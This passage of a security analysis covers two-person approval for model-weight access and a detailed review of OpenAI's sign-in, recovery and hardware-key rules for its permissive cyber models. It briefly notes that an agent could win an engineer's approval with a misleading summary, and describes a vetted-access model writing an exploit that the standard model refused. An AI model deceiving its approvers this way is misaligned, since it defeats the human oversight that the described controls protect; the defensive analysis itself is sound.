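A valid signature shows that somebody touched the security key while the request was waiting, and knew its PIN if the service required one. It doesn't show that they understood the request, because the key usually has no screen and the browser's prompt names the website but not the action. Malware could wait until an engineer starts a routine export, then submit its own request for the engineer to approve by mistake. An agent could cause the same confusion by asking for approval with a misleading summary.

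The service can make this attack harder by sending the description directly to a company-managed phone, where the engineer reads it and approves with a key held on the phone. The attacker would then have to control both devices or hope that the engineer doesn't read the description.

Engineers will stop reading if the messages come too often. RAND's rule of a new touch once 60 seconds have passed could mean up to 480 touches in an eight-hour day of sensitive work. A company that wants people to think before each touch should reserve it for a short list of actions:

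| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read or edit ordinary research code | An open session |
| Connect to the network that holds the weights | A fresh tap |
| Export weights, release a model or loosen a safeguard | Fresh taps from two people |
| Stop a model | A fresh tap from one person |

### When an attacker controls a whole account

An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop and can trick the engineer into touching the key can do anything the engineer's account allows, unless the action also needs a second person's approval. In a 2023 post, Anthropic called for this kind of approval on every system that companies use to develop, train, host or deploy advanced models, and compared it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. It said that large technology companies already worked this way and that small AI companies could too. The post contains no data on how often approvers catch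 a bad request.

The protection depends on keeping the two people separate in practice. The approver should use their own security key on their own laptop, and see a description that comes from the service, not from the requester. The approval should cover one exact version of the code or command, so any later change cancels it. The service should choose the approver. Otherwise an attacker can ask one colleague after another until somebody agrees, as attackers do with help-desk agents.

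Administrators are harder to separate. If one person can install software on both laptops, an attacker who takes over that person's account may be able to supply both approvals. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing tasks so that no individual or team can alone carry out operations with a broad impact. For weight access, this could mean different administrators manage the two laptops. An approver from another team would add separation but may not know the work well enough to recognise a strange request.

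Companies often require a second person's approval to make changes but not to read data. The Hacktron researchers' proposed change never took effect because nobody accepted it, but they could already read files in the repository. An attacker can steal model weights by reading them, so the second approval has to come before the data leave. The request should state the amount of data and the destination, and the service should block any transfer that exceeds that amount or goes elsewhere.

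An approver who receives an unexpected request should refuse it and phone the colleague whose account sent it, using a number already on file. If the colleague didn't make the request, the security team should immediately suspend the account and end its sessions, then check what the attacker could read without anyone's approval.

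## A published case: OpenAI's sign-in rules for its most capable cyber models

OpenAI has published its sign-in and recovery rules for outsiders who use its more permissive cybersecurity models, in enough detail for anyone to test the design. It can't use most of the safeguards a company has for its own staff, because it doesn't own these users' laptops, has usually never met them, and can't ask their managers whether they are really travelling.

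### What vetted users get

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from someone repairing software or someone planning to attack it. Safeguards that stop the attacker also hinder the repairer. OpenAI's solution was to vet people and relax the safeguards for those it approved (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

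OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example based on a known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on the flaw, but GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one. Trusted access was not enough to get the attack run against a live website, but the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do this and tried it on a test server.

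Two separate checks protect these accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the first, an identity check when someone applies. A company called Persona examines a government identity document, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The second check, authentication at every sign-in, shows only that the person holds a credential registered to the account.

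A strong security key can't correct a mistake in the identity check. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply. If any of those owners shouldn't have been approved, a security key would still have let them sign in.

### From any passkey to a physical key

Advanced Account Security began as an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts, meant for people such as journalists, dissidents and researchers. It turns off passwords and requires a passkey or security key, and it covers Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), OpenAI also announced that some vetted users would have to turn it on. OpenAI made this rule stricter over the following months.

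| Date in 2026 | Change for individual members |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber opens |
| 30 April | Advanced Account Security becomes available |
| 1 June | Members who use the most capable and permissive models must turn it on; software passkeys are acceptable |
| 9 July | OpenAI announces that they will need a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or return to default access |
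| 10 August | OpenAI extends the hardware rule to all individual accounts in the programme |
| 1 October | Later deadline for existing users |

OpenAI made the July announcement in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and the August one in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). In August, OpenAI's help page still listed 1 September as the deadline for existing users. By November, OpenAI had changed the deadline to 1 October without explaining why.

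OpenAI currently accepts only a separate security key with current FIDO2 certification, whose private key can't leave it and whose model OpenAI can verify through attestation. This excludes even a device-bound passkey on a laptop, although "hardware-backed" could have included the chip in a laptop or phone. The rule matches the preference for separate keys on high-risk accounts. It also matches how OpenAI protects its own staff, since its security chief calls YubiKeys a standard part of that protection, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI rolls out passkeys for ChatGPT, partners with Yubico*.

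### Different rules for organisations

In April, OpenAI let organisations exempt their staff from Advanced Account Security by stating that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI called this attesting, but the organisation gave only its word, without the cryptographic evidence that a security key supplies.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI still asks for that promise. The instructions in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* cover a business check through Persona and OpenAI's own review, but they don't mention phishing resistance. OpenAI may ask about it at another stage.

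The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models, and Daybreak Red also gives access to models trained for cybersecurity. Organisations that use Red must enforce single sign-on, but single sign-on alone doesn't rule out passwords and app codes.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI reserves Red for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0% of them, against 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access. The test concentrated on the requests that models are most likely to refuse, so it understates what Blue adds for ordinary defensive work. OpenAI's strictest published key rule nevertheless applies to Blue, the less powerful tier. An organisation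 with the most permissive models could apparently let its staff sign in with codes that an attacker could steal with a fake sign-in page.

OpenAI's other controls may partly compensate for this. It knows who its Red customers are, can set terms in their contracts, and by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, only from network addresses that the customer has registered. But a thief could still make use of an employee's phished account. OpenAI could close the gap by changing its published rules to require AAL3, or at least phishing-resistant sign-in, from every Red customer.

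### Losing a key

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* sets out the recovery design. Users register at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices. They also save a set of single-use recovery codes, which OpenAI calls recovery keys. OpenAI turns off recovery by email and text message. Anyone who enters a valid recovery key must wait 48 hours before the account unlocks. Support staff can't reset the password, add a sign-in method or turn the protection off to restore routine access.

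Suppose a freelance security tester has Blue access, one security key, a synced passkey on her phone, and her recovery keys on a sheet of paper.

She leaves the security key on a train. She can still sign in with her phone, so she doesn't need recovery. The safe next step is to delete the lost key from her account at once. But OpenAI may withdraw Daybreak approval from an account with no qualifying hardware key, and she would then have to repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's help pages don't mention a grace period, so she has a reason to leave the lost key active until a new one arrives.

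How dangerous that is depends on whether the key needs a PIN or fingerprint. With passwords turned off, this would be the only barrier for someone who found the key and worked out whose it was. OpenAI doesn't say whether it requires one at every sign-in. The tester could avoid the problem by buying a second security key, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. OpenAI could also let users suspend a lost key for a week or two without losing their approval, as long as they couldn't use the restricted models in the meantime.

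If the thief takes her phone as well, she has to use a recovery key and wait two days. Starting recovery doesn't by itself remove her Daybreak access, but she must still meet the hardware rule, so she should order a new security key as soon as she starts.

### A stolen recovery key

Suppose somebody photographs the tester's sheet of recovery keys. If she realises in time, she can sign in and replace the whole set, which makes the old keys useless.

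If she doesn't, the thief enters one of the keys and the 48-hour delay begins. It protects her only if she finds out and can stop the recovery. OpenAI emails users about logins, but its help pages don't mention a warning when someone starts a recovery. They also don't explain how an owner would cancel one, or whether replacing the recovery keys stops a recovery already under way.

OpenAI may already send a warning and simply not mention it. Test recoveries on volunteers' accounts would show how often owners respond in time.

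A single recovery key also appears to be enough to recover an account, which falls short of NIST's minimum for an account whose owner has passed an identity check. The 48-hour wait partly makes up for this. But OpenAI has already checked every Daybreak member's identity, so it could require them to repeat the check before they regain access to the restricted models, and still unlock the account for everything else after two days.

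A thief might also get the recovery key by phone, without the sheet of paper. The callers that Okta tracked in 2026 showed their victims pages that mentioned a "recovery key", and similar callers could pretend to be from OpenAI and ask a user to confirm their key. OpenAI tells people to keep recovery keys private when they contact support. Since support staff can't restore access, a user can safely assume that anyone who phones and asks for a recovery key is a fraud.

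### Losing everything

If the tester loses both sign-in methods and the paper, she may lose the account for good. Support can explain her options but can't let her back in. She could presumably open a new account and apply again, since OpenAI would check the same passport, but her old conversations would be gone.

This is the strictest part of the design, and it addresses the kind of attack that worked against the Co-op, because a caller can't talk a support agent into doing something the agent has no power to do. OpenAI's wording has softened a little since April, when it said support wouldn't be able to help with recovery at all. The help page now excludes steps to restore "routine access", which may leave room for exceptional cases. If so, those cases need rules as strict as the in-person check for weight custodians.

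Refusing all manual recovery is easier to justify for these users than for operators who may have to stop a model, because a locked-out tester loses only work.

### Can a synced passkey still open the restricted models?

OpenAI lets the tester keep the synced passkey on her phone. It states clearly that this passkey can't satisfy the hardware requirement, but is less clear about whether someone who signs in with it instead of the security key can use the relaxed safeguards.

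The evidence is mixed on whether users must authenticate with the hardware key or only have one on their account. The set-up instructions include a separate step, after the identity check, in which users choose the hardware key or keys they will "use for Daybreak". That step would be odd if the key only had to exist on the account. But OpenAI describes the second passkey as a sign-in method like any other, and never says that Daybreak requires the hardware key at sign-in or before a request. Biometric Update and Forrester, a research firm, both describe the rule as requiring users to authenticate with the hardware key, but they wrote before OpenAI published these instructions.

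If either credential opens the restricted models, the hardware rule protects less, because an attacker can ignore the security key and target the sync account instead.

A Daybreak user could settle this in a few minutes by signing in on a new device with the synced passkey and sending a harmless request that only the relaxed safeguards allow. Until someone publishes the result, users who want full protection should register two security keys and remove every synced passkey. Daybreak is off by default in Codex, so OpenAI could remove the doubt by asking for a signature from the hardware key when the user turns it on.

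### Switching the protection off

Users can turn off Advanced Account Security in their settings. Doing so restores passwords, emailed and texted codes, and email recovery, and removes the recovery keys. The security keys stay on the account but are no longer required to sign in.

The design works fairly well here. A user who turns off the protection can lose Daybreak approval, and turning it back on doesn't restore the approval. To regain it, the user has to fix the settings, verify their identity again and wait for a review. A thief who turns off the protection to make the account easier to keep therefore risks losing the restricted models, but could still read the owner's conversations and any code that Codex can reach.

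Two details need testing. OpenAI says it "may" ask for a secure sign-in before it turns the protection off, so a thief with a stolen session might not need a key. It also doesn't say how quickly approval ends once the protection is off. If that took a day, the thief would have a day of access to the restricted models on an account protected only by a password.

### Forrester's objections

The best-known criticism is Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Its most serious objection concerns programs that call the models automatically through the API. If every call needs a security key, automated work stops whenever nobody is there to touch it, but if calls don't need one, a thief can steal the session and avoid the key.

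OpenAI has in effect chosen the second option for organisations. An organisation's programs use an API key that belongs to one approved internal project, and nobody has to touch a security key. That addresses the worry about outages, but someone who steals the API key can use it without a security key. For GPT-6 Cyber, the thief would normally also have to send requests from one of the customer's registered addresses. The onboarding instructions don't set the same default for GPT-5.6-Cyber or Blue, so customers who use those should ask for it.

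Every service that issues session tokens faces the problem of session theft, although Forrester calls it unique to OpenAI's case. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions and lets users see and end them, but OpenAI doesn't publish how long sessions last, so outsiders can't judge how much the shorter sessions help.

Forrester cites the cost of buying, shipping and replacing keys. This matters less than it first appears, because the rule covers individuals, who need one key, which costs from about $30, and can use a passkey they already have as the second method. The main exception is people in a ChatGPT Business workspace whose Daybreak access is individual, because they have to follow the individual rule. Email and text-message recovery return when the user turns off the setting, although Forrester writes that OpenAI disables them permanently.

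Its point about people with limited dexterity or poor vision is harder to answer. OpenAI describes no exemption for users who have difficulty handling a small physical key. A key that stays plugged into the laptop would help some of them, but a thief who took the laptop would also have the key.

Forrester also expects the rule to shut out people in countries where security keys are hard to buy. OpenAI first offered its discounted pair of YubiKeys in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area. In September Yubico (2026) added ten more countries, including Egypt, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico. Users elsewhere can register other makers' keys that meet the requirements, but if they have to order from abroad, customs may hold the keys for a month. Some people face a bigger obstacle than getting a key, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and has restricted access in places it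 considers high-risk.

Forrester's alternative is a device-bound passkey in software, together with a password manager that syncs it and continuous checks on the user's behaviour. The first two parts conflict, since a key that a password manager can sync isn't device-bound. The proposal is therefore a synced passkey with extra monitoring. That would be a reasonable choice for most ChatGPT accounts, and probably for some Blue users, but it would again let an attacker get in through the sync account.

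### What the supplier claims, and what nobody has measured

Yubico sells the keys and is OpenAI's partner, so its statements about the rule are partly advertising. Yubico argues in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that hardware keys disrupt criminals who create, verify and resell accounts. The argument is plausible for stolen accounts, because the thief can't copy the key, but weaker for accounts that criminals set up to sell, because the seller can mail the key to the buyer.

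Yubico's claims go further than OpenAI's rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* (2026) carried Yubico's announcement for the June deadline, which called hardware-backed passkeys "no longer optional", although OpenAI accepted software passkeys at the time. The announcement also said that tapping a YubiKey makes sure a verified human authorises high-consequence AI actions. OpenAI describes the key as a way to sign in and set up access, and does not mention a tap for individual actions.

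No published figures seem to show whether the rules have reduced account takeovers. OpenAI's announcements contain none, and neither do Yubico's. A fall in takeovers would be hard to attribute to the hardware key, because most of the protection against phishing should have come in June, when the members covered by the first rule could no longer use passwords or texted codes. The later change mainly protects against someone who breaks into a sync account, and only if a synced passkey can't open the restricted models. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to publish takeovers per 1,000 accounts for each period and how each attacker got in. The number of people who locked themselves out would be just as useful, because lockouts are the main drawback of refusing manual recovery.

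### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have published an equivalent rule for outside users of restricted models. Anthropic has relied more on keeping the group small. In April 2026 it limited its Mythos model to about 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasts this with OpenAI's more open approach. Neither report covers how users sign in.

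With 50 partners, Anthropic could set sign-in rules in each contract and check them one by one. Those rules might well be stricter than OpenAI's rules for its Red customers. But a short list of partners doesn't keep everyone else out, and outsiders reached Mythos by guessing its online address. Because Anthropic's terms for its partners aren't public, nobody outside can check them for gaps like those OpenAI's help pages reveal.
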